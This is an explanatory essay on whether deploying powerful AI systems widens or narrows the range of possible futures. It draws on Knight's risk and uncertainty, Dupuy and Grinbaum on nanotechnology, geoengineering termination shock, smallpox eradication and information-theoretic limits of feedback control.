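# Whether deploying powerful AI systems widens or narrows the range of possible futures

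## What it means for the range of futures to widen or narrow

An AI system powerful enough to run an electricity grid, do scientific research or advise a government changes which future comes about. It may also change how many different futures remain possible, how well anyone can forecast them, and how much say people have in the outcome. Whether deploying such systems widens or narrows the range of possible futures is a question for AI safety, the philosophy of technology and economics, and there is a plausible argument for each answer.

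One view is that powerful AI narrows the range of futures by increasing control over them. An agent that has a target and can correct deviations from it will steer many different starting points towards the same outcome, and a more powerful agent should do this more thoroughly. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) listed control of the future and better prediction among the ways to reduce uncertainty, and tied both to the general progress of technology and knowledge. On this view, a very capable AI system would greatly reduce uncertainty.

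The other starts from novelty. A large intervention leads to inventions, rivalries and habits that nobody could have listed beforehand, because they did not yet exist. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who writes on technology and catastrophe, said in a 2005 lecture that anyone who unleashes a complex process needs to know its results in advance, but that its complexity makes this impossible.

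Both could be true of the same deployment, because "range" has more than one meaning.

### Three meanings of "range"

The range of futures is the spread of outcomes at a stated date. It can mean the outcomes that could happen, whatever anybody believes. It can mean the outcomes a particular observer expects, with more weight on some than on others. Or it can mean the outcomes that some person or group could still bring about by deciding to.

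Suppose engineers dam a river above a valley. A hydrologist who could forecast next June's water level to within two metres can now forecast it to within ten centimetres, so the range of levels the hydrologist expects has narrowed. The possible events now include the dam's failure. The dam has also shifted choice from the farmers whose fields lie under the reservoir, who can no longer pick a crop, to the dam's operator, who can pick a water level. Asking whether the dam "made the future more certain" doesn't distinguish between these three changes.

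With AI, it is easier to confuse uncertainty about the future with the range of futures still possible, because most published statements about AI's future describe expectations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, gives scenarios for 2030 that run from a plateau near present capabilities to dramatic acceleration. That wide range reflects the state of the evidence and doesn't show whether the course of AI is itself unsettled, or how much of it anyone can still decide. The most extreme loss of choice is lock-in, in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

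### Unsettled or merely unknown

The gap between what could happen and what someone expects rests on an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty and indeterminacy. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing something that is already settled, or that somebody could in principle know. Indeterminacy means that the future is not yet settled, whatever anyone knows. If last night's vote count is in a sealed envelope, everyone who has not opened it has epistemic uncertainty about the result. Next year's vote may be indeterminate if it depends on decisions that nobody has yet made.

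Dupuy introduces the distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy with a remark about the physicist Werner Heisenberg, whose 1927 relations limit how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. The German *bestimmt* can mean "determined", "certain" or "precise". Dupuy says that by using the word *Unbestimmtheitsrelation*, Heisenberg avoided a choice between the two that English and French speakers have to make.

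The ambiguity that Dupuy points to is real, but it hardly came from Heisenberg's choice of one word. In the abstract of *Über den anschaulichen Inhalt der quantentheoretischen Kinematik und Mechanik*, Heisenberg (1927) used another word, *Ungenauigkeit* (inaccuracy). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle*, he favoured both terms and moved freely between discussing what experimenters can measure, what they can know and what is really there. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about which of these the uncertainty relations limit.

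The distinction matters for what people should do, because more research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot settle what is still open. Dupuy objects that the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures, assumes that further study could fill every gap in knowledge. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, goes further and argues that uncertainty and indeterminacy call for different kinds of decision. When it is indeterminate which outcome an act will lead to, a rational agent has to resolve the matter arbitrarily, and that choice then constrains the agent's later ones.

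Knight made a different distinction, which readers often confuse with this one. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, as with fire insurance, and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. The two distinctions are independent. The decay of a radioactive atom is indeterminate on the common reading of quantum physics, but it counts as risk because physicists know its odds very precisely. The contents of a stranger's diary are already settled, yet they count as uncertainty because there are no frequencies from which to calculate the odds. Economists largely dropped Knight's distinction after the statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s how to assign a subjective probability to anything at all. Dupuy regards that as a loss, because Savage's approach treats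 all uncertainty as a state of somebody's knowledge.

Few situations in policy are as close to unique as the first deployment of a new kind of AI system. Any probabilities people assign to its results are therefore opinions in Knight's sense, even if they are carefully formed.

### Action-induced indeterminacy

Action-induced indeterminacy is the claim that an action makes the future less settled than it would otherwise have been, by starting processes whose results did not previously exist to be predicted. The term is used here for convenience and is not established, but the idea is old. The political thinker Hannah Arendt built an account of human action around it, and Dupuy and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum later applied it to nanotechnology.

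Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, sorts "action uncertainty" by its causes: the world may be indeterministic, the agent may lack the computing power to work out an action's effects, the agent may not know the present state of the world, or other agents may be acting at the same time. Werner notes that the more agents there are, the less any one agent's strategy determines the result, which is directly relevant to AI deployments that add many new agents to the world. Lin, in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, argues that there is no absolute line between actions with determinate effects and those without, because much depends on the level of description. Tossing a coin onto a table has a determinate effect if the question is whether the coin ends up on the table, but an indeterminate one if the question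 is which face shows.

Whether an action widens or narrows the range of futures can depend on what it is compared with, which neither term specifies. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) diagrams an agent at a moment w0. If the agent acts, the next moment will be w1, w2 or w3, and the action does not settle which. If the agent refrains, the next moment will be one of w4 to wn. All of these moments are open before the decision, and either choice closes off some of them. Every action therefore narrows the range compared with the moment before the decision, and can widen it only compared with refraining. If n is 5, acting leaves three outcomes open and refraining leaves two, so acting widens the range. If n is 20, refraining leaves seventeen, so acting narrows it.

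The diagram captures only a weak version of action-induced indeterminacy, in which an action leads to more branches or more evenly weighted ones. The definition also includes results that did not previously exist to be predicted, which the diagram cannot show because a tree drawn in advance already contains all its branches. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) contrasts the tree with a picture in which the present constrains the near future only probabilistically and leaves the far future, beyond some horizon, radically open, so that nobody could have listed the possible paths. The strong version, which includes these new results, needs something like that picture and is much harder to test, since nobody can count futures that cannot be listed.

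### If the world is deterministic

A determinist will object that all this is an illusion. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, give definitions that make the objection precise. A history is a system's path through its possible states over time. It is deterministic if, at every point, what has happened so far has only one possible continuation. If every history is deterministic, acting leads to exactly one future and so does refraining, so neither leaves a wider range of futures than the other. At the level of physics, action-induced indeterminacy would then be false.

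One reply is to give up the claim about what could happen and claim only that some actions make the future harder to forecast, which is still a substantial claim. Dupuy tries to defend a stronger one. Dupuy grants that a falling die is a deterministic system, but one so sensitive to its starting conditions that only an infinite calculator could predict it. Dupuy argues that this uncertainty is objective for us because human finiteness is permanent, unlike a gap in knowledge that research might close. The appeal to permanence is the weak point, because how far ahead a finite predictor can forecast depends on its instruments and computing power, which AI systems may improve.

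List and Pivato argue more carefully that a system can have several possible futures at a higher level even if each microscopic state has only one. Suppose a toy market has two possible microscopic states that look the same to anyone who tracks only prices, and that have the same price history up to today. The market always stays calm from one state and always crashes from the other, so the same price history has two possible continuations. List and Pivato argue that chance at this higher level is objective and can't be reduced to ignorance. A trader who knows the complete price history still faces two possible continuations, while a trader who missed last week's prices is also ignorant of part of that history.

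List had earlier used a similar two-level model to defend free will. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that the model is formally consistent but find it philosophically insufficient. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses assumptions List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which determinism in physics carries over to the level of agents, so that they cannot do otherwise. Both replies concern free will, so the narrower claim about chance might stand even if they succeed. Someone who thinks that only the physical level is real will not accept the claim about chance either.

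People care about coarse outcomes, such as who governs or what electricity costs. For practical purposes, an action widens the range of futures when it makes those outcomes depend on small details that no coarse description includes and that did not affect them before. The claim that an action does this is compatible with deterministic physics, and evidence can count for or against it.

### Baseline, date and observer

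The baseline is the future without the deployment. The present is a poor baseline because the world would have changed anyway. For example, a competitor might have released a similar system, or a government might have banned all such systems. The baseline therefore also includes a range of possible futures. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues for modelling AI futures as branching pathways in which society and technology shape each other, and this argument applies equally to the world without a given system.

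Whether the range of futures widens or narrows can depend on the date being forecast. The dam makes next June's water level easier to forecast but may make the valley's condition in a century harder to forecast. Growth also makes later dates harder to forecast, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that under exponential or faster growth the margins of uncertainty "rapidly explode". If a quantity grows by somewhere between 10% and 30% a year, the high estimate is about 1.2 times the low one after one year and about 28 times the low one after twenty.

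The expected range of futures depends on who is estimating it. A company that has tested a system for months will expect a different range from a town that first hears of it on the day of release. The range also depends on whether the observer shares their predictions. The *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) describe what the philosopher Jenann Ismael calls "interference": an agent who learns of a prediction can decide to do the opposite, so even a determined future remains open given what the person deliberating knows. Dupuy gives the example of a financial bubble, which would burst at once if everyone came to believe a forecast that it will burst in March. Forecasts about AI may also affect what they predict, since, as *Why do we need social singularity?* notes, awareness of possible disruption can influence the decisions that shape the outcome.

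### Measures of spread

Even with the baseline, date and observer fixed, "wider" needs a measure, and there are several to choose from. Support is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a fair die has about 2.58 bits. For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. Tail probability is the chance of an outcome beyond a chosen threshold.

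These measures can rank the same two worlds in opposite orders. In World A, the baseline, the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. World B is the world after some deployment. Its outcome also follows a normal distribution with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%. The variance of B is 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.25, compared with 1 for A.

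| Measure | World A | World B | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | every number | every number | neither |
| Distance from 0 that contains half the probability | 0.67 | 0.34 | A |
| Entropy | 2.05 bits | between 1.09 and 1.17 bits | A |
| Variance | 1 | about 1.25 | B |
| Chance of a value more than 2 from 0 | 4.6% | 0.85% | A |
| Chance of a value more than 5 from 0 | about 1 in 1.7 million | about 1 in 160 | B |

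Someone planning next month's budget would call B the more certain world, while an insurer would call it far less certain, and both would be reading the same distribution correctly. Even comparing tail probabilities gives different answers depending on where the tail begins.

Entropy also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. An even chance of tea or coffee has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even chance of peace or war. Variance accounts for distance, but it combines everyday fluctuation and rare disaster in one number. Physicists' use of the standard deviation illustrates the risk of picking a measure out of habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they made it their general measure of quantum uncertainty with little or no discussion of whether it was appropriate, and that Heisenberg's and Bohr's own arguments do not fit it. All of these measures, including support,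 also presuppose a probability distribution, and Knight thought nobody had one for a unique event.

A feedback loop can produce a distribution shaped like World B's. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its own later input, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Gain is the number by which a change is multiplied on each trip around the loop. After five trips, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.03 if the gain is 0.5, and grows to about 7.6 if the gain is 1.5. Dupuy holds that amplifying loops are typical of technical systems, and that small fluctuations early on can give such a system a direction that is purely accidental but looks like fate from the inside. A system whose gain stays below 1 on most days and rises above 1 on a few would look much like World B, calmer than the baseline nearly all the time but occasionally very far from it.

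## Nanotechnology, geoengineering and the argument that intervention opens new futures

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt separated making from acting. A carpenter knows what a table should look like before starting, and the work ends when the table is finished. Someone who acts, for instance by founding a party or leading a revolt, starts a process among other people that has no built-in end and that nobody can predict. Arendt thought that modern science had extended this kind of action from politics to nature.

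*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) quotes the passage at length and applies it to nanotechnology. In it, Arendt describes how scientists moved from observing nature to provoking processes that might otherwise have stayed dormant, and then to creating processes that would never exist without human beings, which she called acting into nature. On this account, the outcome is uncertain whenever people start such a process, and some of these processes are irreversible. But a process that depends on people to exist can still be predictable, as when a refrigerator keeps its shelves at four degrees.

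The French sociologist Edgar Morin called a more general version of this idea the "ecology of action". In *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, he argues that as soon as an action enters its surroundings, it interacts with other actions and feedback loops, so its effects depart from what was intended and are sometimes the opposite. President Chirac dissolved the French parliament to secure a majority, but the election produced a socialist one. Egypt built the Aswan dam to regulate the Nile and generate electricity, but the dam also held back the silt that had fertilised the valley, and farmers left for Cairo.

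Morin's examples mostly show that actions can fail to achieve what was intended, not that they widen the range of possible futures. People in France already knew that the left might win an election. Chirac's decision to call an early one did widen what could happen in 1997, because the right would otherwise have kept its majority until the vote due in 1998. Whether it widened what could happen by the end of 1998 is much less clear. Morin also picks actions that went wrong and doesn't count those that went roughly as planned.

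In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025) applies similar reasoning to technology and argues that if society knew which technologies were coming, it could most likely develop them right away. This goes too far, because the physicist Richard Feynman described building substances atom by atom in 1959, thirty years before IBM researchers spelled out their company's name in xenon atoms. People can often forecast that some kind of discovery will come, or list the possible results of an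 experiment, without knowing what they will learn. Popper's argument also applies whether or not anyone intervenes, since people keep learning either way. For it to support the view that intervention widens the range of futures, the intervention must speed up discovery or make more outcomes depend on it.

In a 1948 lecture that Dupuy and Grinbaum cite, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a more specific reason to expect surprises from machines. The neural network pioneers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had argued that a network of idealised neurons can compute any behaviour that can be described unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that such descriptions always exist in practice. A person can describe how to recognise a triangle, but the general ability to see visual analogies may have no description simpler than the network itself.

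Von Neumann also conjectured a threshold of complexity, below which organisation can only decrease and above which it can grow. According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, he supposed that at this threshold an object's structure becomes simpler than a description of what the object can do. Its builder would be as helpless before it as people are before complex natural phenomena. Today's large neural networks fit this description quite well. Their developers can write down every parameter in a network and still have to test it to find out what it can do.

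A machine's behaviour can be fully determined, however, even when nobody can describe it in advance. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, a live cell on a grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Each starting pattern has exactly one future under these rules, but no general method can work out whether an arbitrary pattern will eventually die out.

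Together, these ideas give an argument for action-induced indeterminacy, the claim that an action leaves the future less settled than it would otherwise have been:

1. A large technological intervention starts processes that would not have occurred without it.
2. These processes interact with their surroundings, including people who react to them, and escape the control of whoever started them.
3. Their results depend on discoveries that nobody has yet made, and on structures too complex for anyone to describe in advance.
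4. Nobody can therefore list the results when the intervention begins.
5. Without the intervention, the future would have been more settled.
6. The intervention therefore makes the future less settled.

Arendt, Morin, Popper and von Neumann all give some support to the first four steps. None of them shows that the future would have been more settled without the intervention, which the conclusion requires. Also, which possible futures people can list depends on what they know, and doesn't establish what is settled.

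### Nanotechnology and the wish to be surprised

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Dupuy and Grinbaum think what is new about it is the ambition to build things that organise themselves and become more complex, which they trace to von Neumann. Its champions usually present it as precise control over where each part goes, but Dupuy and Grinbaum don't consider this new, since chemists have been manipulating atoms for at least two centuries. Engineers who aim for self-organisation will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. On this account, people will lose control of their technology "by design", rather than through an accident or an attack.

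Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that most of the nanotechnology of their time consisted of new materials, whose main danger was toxicity, and say they are mainly interested in the ideas driving the field. But in their own example of self-organisation, researchers used a self-organising molecule to make the result more exact. In 2003 scientists in Israel used DNA as a scaffold to build transistors out of carbon nanotubes, and one of them explained that the DNA determines where the nanotubes will sit. *Nanotechnology, Contingency and Finitude* quotes a similar hope from another writer on the field, that chemists who design the right molecules need only throw them together in a container to get the structure they want. Some later products, such as the fatty particles that carry the RNA in several Covid-19 vaccines, are made in roughly this way. The particles assemble themselves when manufacturers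 mix the ingredients, and manufacturers rely on them coming out at a consistent size.

People can use self-organisation to produce predictable results as well as surprising ones. The argument that intervention opens new futures is therefore stronger for systems that people build to find out what they will do than for systems where they discard any batch that turns out unexpectedly.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also claim that uncertainty about future technology is objective but not random. A future discovery or catastrophe is a singular event, so, like the cases Knight called uncertain, it has no frequency from which to estimate its probability. They argue that the uncertainty is objective because it comes from the structure of the systems concerned, and not only from gaps in someone's knowledge. Their two main reasons are tipping points and the part society plays in technology.

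A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly into a very different state. Far from the threshold, the system's path is predictable and a cost-benefit calculation gives an unsurprising answer. Dupuy and Grinbaum say the calculation becomes meaningless close to the threshold. Even if they are right, this doesn't settle whether intervention widens the range of futures, because an intervention can push a system towards a threshold or pull it back. Pushing it closer makes its state depend on small disturbances that would previously have died away, while pulling it back reduces that dependence.

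The claim about society is more original. Forecasters commonly treat human decisions, such as a government's choice to ban or fund a technology, as inputs from outside the system they are predicting. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that these decisions depend partly on published forecasts and also determine the future, so society is part of the system it is trying to predict.

### What Breuer's theorem can support

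Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that a participant faces a fundamental limit, citing a theorem by the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer. As they state it, an observer inside a self-referential system can never have full information about the system's state. They conclude that one can "prove mathematically" that society cannot know with certainty where technological progress will lead, or predict its own future state with certainty.

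A small example shows the reasoning behind the theorem, which Breuer published in the 1990s. Suppose a system has ten switches, each up or down, and six of them form an observer's memory. The whole system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and the memory has 2⁶ = 64. Each state of the memory is compatible with sixteen states of the whole system, which differ only in the four switches outside the memory. If all of these combinations can occur, the observer cannot use any record in its memory to tell the sixteen apart. Breuer's proof is more general and covers both classical and quantum systems, but it also depends on the fact that the whole system can differ while the observer's part stays the same.

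This limit on self-knowledge is real, but it supports much less than Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude from it. It prevents an observer from distinguishing every exact state of the whole system, which few people need to do to plan for the future. The observer with six switches could still keep an accurate count of how many of the other four are up, since that takes only five different records. Similarly, a society that cannot track its every molecule might still forecast its population, its electricity demand or the approximate price of a computer chip.

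The theorem also concerns what someone inside the system can find out. Someone outside it might be able to measure the exact state, so the limit is a form of epistemic uncertainty, even if it is permanent for the people inside. Dupuy and Grinbaum criticize scenario writers for confusing a future that is still open with one that nobody can know for certain, but they come close to making the same mistake here.

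The limit also applies to every society at all times. A village without electricity cannot record its own complete state, and neither can a city full of nanotechnology laboratories. Because the limit is the same with or without an intervention, it is not evidence that the intervention widened the range of possible futures.

Dupuy and Grinbaum's point about published forecasts does not depend on the theorem, as Dupuy's example of the financial bubble shows. They use two pictures of time to explain how a participant should reason about such cases. In "occurring time", the past is fixed and the future is a tree of branches, as in an ordinary decision diagram. In "projected time", past and future form a loop. People react to an expected future, and their reactions help bring about the actual one. A coherent forecast has to be a fixed point, meaning it comes true once people have reacted to it.

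This second picture fits badly with the claim that intervention opens new futures. In projected time the future is fixed, so it has no range to widen. Dupuy and Grinbaum's recommended method even depends on narrowing, because it asks society to settle on an image of the future attractive and credible enough that people make it real. They also describe a negative version, in which people treat a catastrophe as inevitable so that they will prevent it. Their example is a London police commissioner who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack was bound to get through and that his job was to make sure it did not.

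The case of nanotechnology still gives us good reason to distrust forecasts that leave out people's reactions. Whether those reactions make outcomes more varied depends on what they are. A forecast of a bank's collapse can set off a run on the bank, while a forecast of traffic can send drivers onto other routes and leave the roads quieter than usual.

### Solar geoengineering and termination shock

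Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a small part of incoming sunlight back into space. In the method that has attracted the most attention, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering at a scale that would change the climate, but it is a useful test case because it is meant to hold temperature closer to a target and because researchers have estimated how large a new danger it would create.

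The danger is termination shock, which Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, define as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures after deployment ceases. The particles would mask warming from greenhouse gases without removing them, so the masked warming would appear quickly if spraying stopped. This would happen only if the cooling was large and spraying stopped suddenly for many months or longer.

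People have time to respond because the particles take a while to fall out of the stratosphere, and the oceans and atmosphere then take time to warm. The table uses Parker and Irvine's figures for both processes, except for the particle values from one year onward, which follow from their assumption that the quantity falls to about 37% of its previous level each year.

| Time | Particles left after spraying stops | Share of eventual warming after an instantaneous change in the energy reaching the planet |
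|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98% | not given |
| 1 month | 92% | about 7% |
| 1 year | 37% | about 25% |
| 10 years | almost none | about 50% |
| 100 years | none | about 75% |

Actual warming would lag somewhat behind the last column, because the particles would disappear gradually, but the table can still be used to estimate a shock. If spraying were offsetting 2°C of warming, about 1°C would return within roughly a decade, on top of any warming from continuing emissions. For comparison, the peak rate in a standard scenario of very high emissions without geoengineering is about 0.5°C per decade. If spraying were offsetting only 0.4°C, the first decade would bring about 0.2°C, the threshold that Parker and Irvine adopt from an earlier proposal. SRM360's *What is termination shock* describes a modelled deployment that starts in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5°C. If the deployment stopped suddenly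 after some decades, temperatures would rebound over about a decade towards the level they would have reached without it, possibly at several times the normal rate.

Solar geoengineering would therefore add a possible event that is not in the baseline. It might also make most years more predictable, but that is uncertain. According to the University of Exeter, the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) finds major uncertainty about how much cooling is achievable and whether some regional effects would get worse. If geoengineering did hold temperatures near a target, the result would resemble World B in the previous section, with outcomes close together nearly all the time and a small chance of one far away.

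How much that small chance matters depends on its size. If a lasting stop had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 9.5%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 1%. Nobody has the data to estimate the true figure, so the disagreement is mostly about politics.

Parker and Irvine argue that fairly simple policies could make rapid warming after an interruption in spraying unlikely. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and resume spraying in the months before temperatures rose much. They estimate that a very large deployment would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year after that. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before a new system cost the twenty largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. One government could not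 end the cooling by itself if others were able to continue it. Anyone who wanted to stop could phase out the cooling gradually, taking about fifty years for each degree.

McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that a distributed system would require governments and companies to trust one another for decades, possibly centuries. Spare equipment would also give its owner great power if the main system failed, so each country would have a reason to build its own and perhaps to sabotage its rivals'. Measures meant to prevent termination shock could then make it more likely. McKinnon adds that governments have long been able to afford action on climate change but have not taken enough, so the low cost of restarting is weak evidence that anyone would restart.

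This last point is strong, but less decisive than it looks, because the benefits of cutting emissions arrive slowly and mostly go to other countries, whereas a government facing rapid warming within a few years could stop it for a small part of its budget. The warning about rivalry over spare equipment is harder to dismiss, because McKinnon argues only that the stakes are too high to assume it wouldn't happen. The reply matters for the range of futures mainly because safeguards are interventions too, and a plan to remove one bad outcome can create incentives that lead to others.

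Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, discuss another such possibility, which they call counter-geoengineering. A country that objected to the cooling might release something to warm the planet again or to neutralise the particles. The threat might deter a government from acting alone, or it might destabilise relations between countries. No one would have a reason to build such a technology if solar geoengineering did not exist. But researchers described it before anyone had deployed either technology, just as they described termination shock. So geoengineering gives good support to the weak version of action-induced indeterminacy, in which an action adds branches to the tree, but little to the strong version, in which nobody could have drawn the branches beforehand.

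Geoengineering could also leave people with fewer choices. If nobody can end the cooling alone, a sudden stop is unlikely, but Parker and Irvine acknowledge that people harmed by the cooling may also be unable to end it, particularly if they are poor and have little political influence. They accept that this adds some weight to earlier warnings about lock-in. Deployment might thus make a new kind of disaster possible, make next year's temperature easier to forecast and leave most countries with less say.

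A nuclear war or severe pandemic that destroyed every country's ability to spray would also lead to rapid warming. Parker and Irvine cite work suggesting that this combination could conceivably threaten human survival. Multiplying the chance of war by the chance of termination would understate the risk of both happening, because war could cause termination.

### Acting from inside the system

The political scientist Katzenstein discusses geoengineering and AI together. He proposes replacing the word "intervention" with "intravention", because an intervention seems to come from outside. In his account, people are part of the natural and technological processes they try to change, and those processes change them in return. He describes global warming as an intravention in the material conditions of life, and AI as one in what he calls humanity's symbolic habitat, especially language. He contrasts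 a "small world" of calculable risk with a "large world" in which some possibilities are beyond anyone's imagination.

If using a technology changes what people want or how they describe their choices, they will judge outcomes before and after by different standards. A farmer who gives up a field because of a dam knows what is gone, but someone whose habits of writing and thinking have formed around an AI system may not be able to describe the alternative. This could reduce people's effective choices even as the number of things they can do increases.

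As an argument for a wider range of futures, though, intravention has the same weakness as Breuer's theorem. People have always been part of the systems they change, so this fact alone can't distinguish one technology from another. Mutual influence can also be predictable. In Morin's example of a thermostat, heating changes the temperature and the temperature switches the heating on and off, which keeps the room at about 20°C.

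The history of drilling gives Katzenstein better evidence. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and it helped make the United States the largest producer of both. The same techniques later helped engineers reach underground heat, which can generate electricity without burning fuel, so an industry that had added to global warming created a tool for reducing it. In this case, a technology did open an option that was not practical before. But engineers had long known about geothermal heat and had developed some of it in California in the 1960s, so only the route to it was surprising.

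### Three objections

Much of the evidence for the widening argument consists of surprises, and a surprise need not mean that the future was unsettled. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium persisted in sheep on the Cumbrian hills in England for longer than scientists had predicted. *Nanotechnology, Contingency and Finitude* cites the sociologist Brian Wynne's explanation that the predictions rested on measurements from the 1960s, when researchers were interested in the dose to a person standing on the ground. They had not studied how caesium moves chemically through soil, which matters when sheep eat the grass and people eat the sheep. Researchers could have studied this chemistry before the accident, but experts learned only afterwards that they had expected too narrow a range of outcomes.

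A lack of surprise does not prove that the range of possible futures stayed the same. If planners list two hundred possible results of a policy and one of them happens, nobody is surprised, but the policy may still have made a hundred and fifty of them possible. Counting surprises measures how good the forecasts were, not how far the possible outcomes differ from the baseline.

Another objection is that inaction, the baseline, can also bring surprises. If nobody sprayed particles into the stratosphere, the world would still have greenhouse gases, whose effects are also uncertain. Katzenstein cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who warned that the extreme outcomes of climate change matter more than the middle estimate. Geoengineering might create a risk of termination shock while reducing the risk that unmasked warming crosses some threshold. Someone who counts only the first risk will always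 find that intervention widens the range of futures.

Hamilton (2012), in *The Philosophy of Geoengineering*, sketches a view on which the Earth will always resist human control. Even if that were true, it would apply to the consequences of past emissions as much as to any attempt to correct them. Hamilton's example shows how little of the baseline is untouched nature. Climatologists expected the next ice age in about 50,000 years, and now expect that a century or so of burning fossil fuels will prevent it. This large, unintended change replaced a fairly predictable future with a warmer one, but it did not obviously widen the range of possible futures.

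The strongest counterexamples are large interventions that made outcomes more predictable, and smallpox vaccination is probably the clearest. For centuries, smallpox deaths in a given city and year could range from a few to thousands. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Since then, forecasters could safely predict zero natural smallpox deaths. The campaign reached people in every part of the world and changed how one of the world's deadliest viruses spread. It succeeded partly because smallpox has no animal reservoir and the virus could not react to a forecast.

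Smallpox vaccination partly fits the widening argument, because as countries stopped vaccinating, more people grew up without immunity, and a release of the virus today could spread further than it would have in 1970. This resembles termination shock, in that long protection leaves people more exposed if it fails. In 1978 a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that investigators linked to a laboratory in the building where she worked. But smallpox killed several hundred million people in the twentieth century, and the new danger has so far been very small in comparison. An intervention can add an unlikely outcome and still narrow the range of futures by almost any measure people care about.

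### Shifting the odds

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), the researcher danah boyd objects to both sides of the public argument about AI for treating a particular outcome as inevitable. She proposes asking how a technology changes the probabilities of different futures. A bridge, for example, makes some patterns of life in a city easier and others harder, and chemotherapy changes a patient's prospects without guaranteeing a result. According to boyd, saying that any future is possible would be just as unhelpful as determinism, since some futures are more likely than others.

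Taken literally, this view implies that the same kind of change can widen or narrow the range of possible futures, depending on the starting point. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's chance of surviving five years from 10% to 50%. The entropy of the outcome rises from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the patient's future is less certain, but almost anyone would welcome the change. If another patient's chance rises by the same forty percentage points, from 50% to 90%, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. People sometimes want an intervention to widen the range, especially when a bad outcome is otherwise nearly certain.

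The approach works less well where the argument from new futures is strongest, which is with inventions that nobody has yet imagined. Assigning probabilities requires a list of outcomes, and these inventions cannot be on it. A forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else", but cannot say how bad or good that would be. boyd's view is therefore a reply only to the weak version of action-induced indeterminacy. The strong version, however, gives little help to someone who has to decide, because the unlisted outcomes could as easily follow from not acting.

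In part, boyd draws on medicine for a way to cope with this. A good doctor runs tests, asks how the patient feels and changes the treatment in response, rather than choosing the whole course at the start and waiting for the result. The doctor doesn't need to foresee a reaction if they can detect it in time and have another drug to try. Early in 2024, boyd saw few comparable arrangements outside the sciences for observing what AI was changing and using the results to guide its development.

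## When a controller with a sensor removes uncertainty

A doctor who runs a test, changes a treatment and then tests again is using feedback. Engineers have a mathematical theory of what feedback can achieve. That theory gives the strongest formal support for the view that powerful systems narrow the range of futures, because it relates how much uncertainty a controller can remove to how much information it takes in.

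A controller is anything that acts on a system to bring it to some state or keep it there. Open-loop control acts without information about the system's present state, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. Closed-loop control uses that information, like a sprinkler that switches on when a probe finds dry soil. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much more uncertainty closed-loop control can remove than open-loop control.

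### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The theorem covers a system that starts in an uncertain state X, undergoes one action and ends in a new state X′. The controller's setting, C, determines which action it takes. The limit is:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

- ΔH_closed is H(X) − H(X′), the entropy of the starting state minus that of the final state. It measures how many bits of uncertainty the closed-loop controller removes.
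- I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. It equals H(X) − H(X|C), where H(X|C) is the average entropy of the starting state for someone who knows the controller's setting.
- ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any single action could achieve without a sensor, from any starting distribution.

Each bit of information that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind action could.

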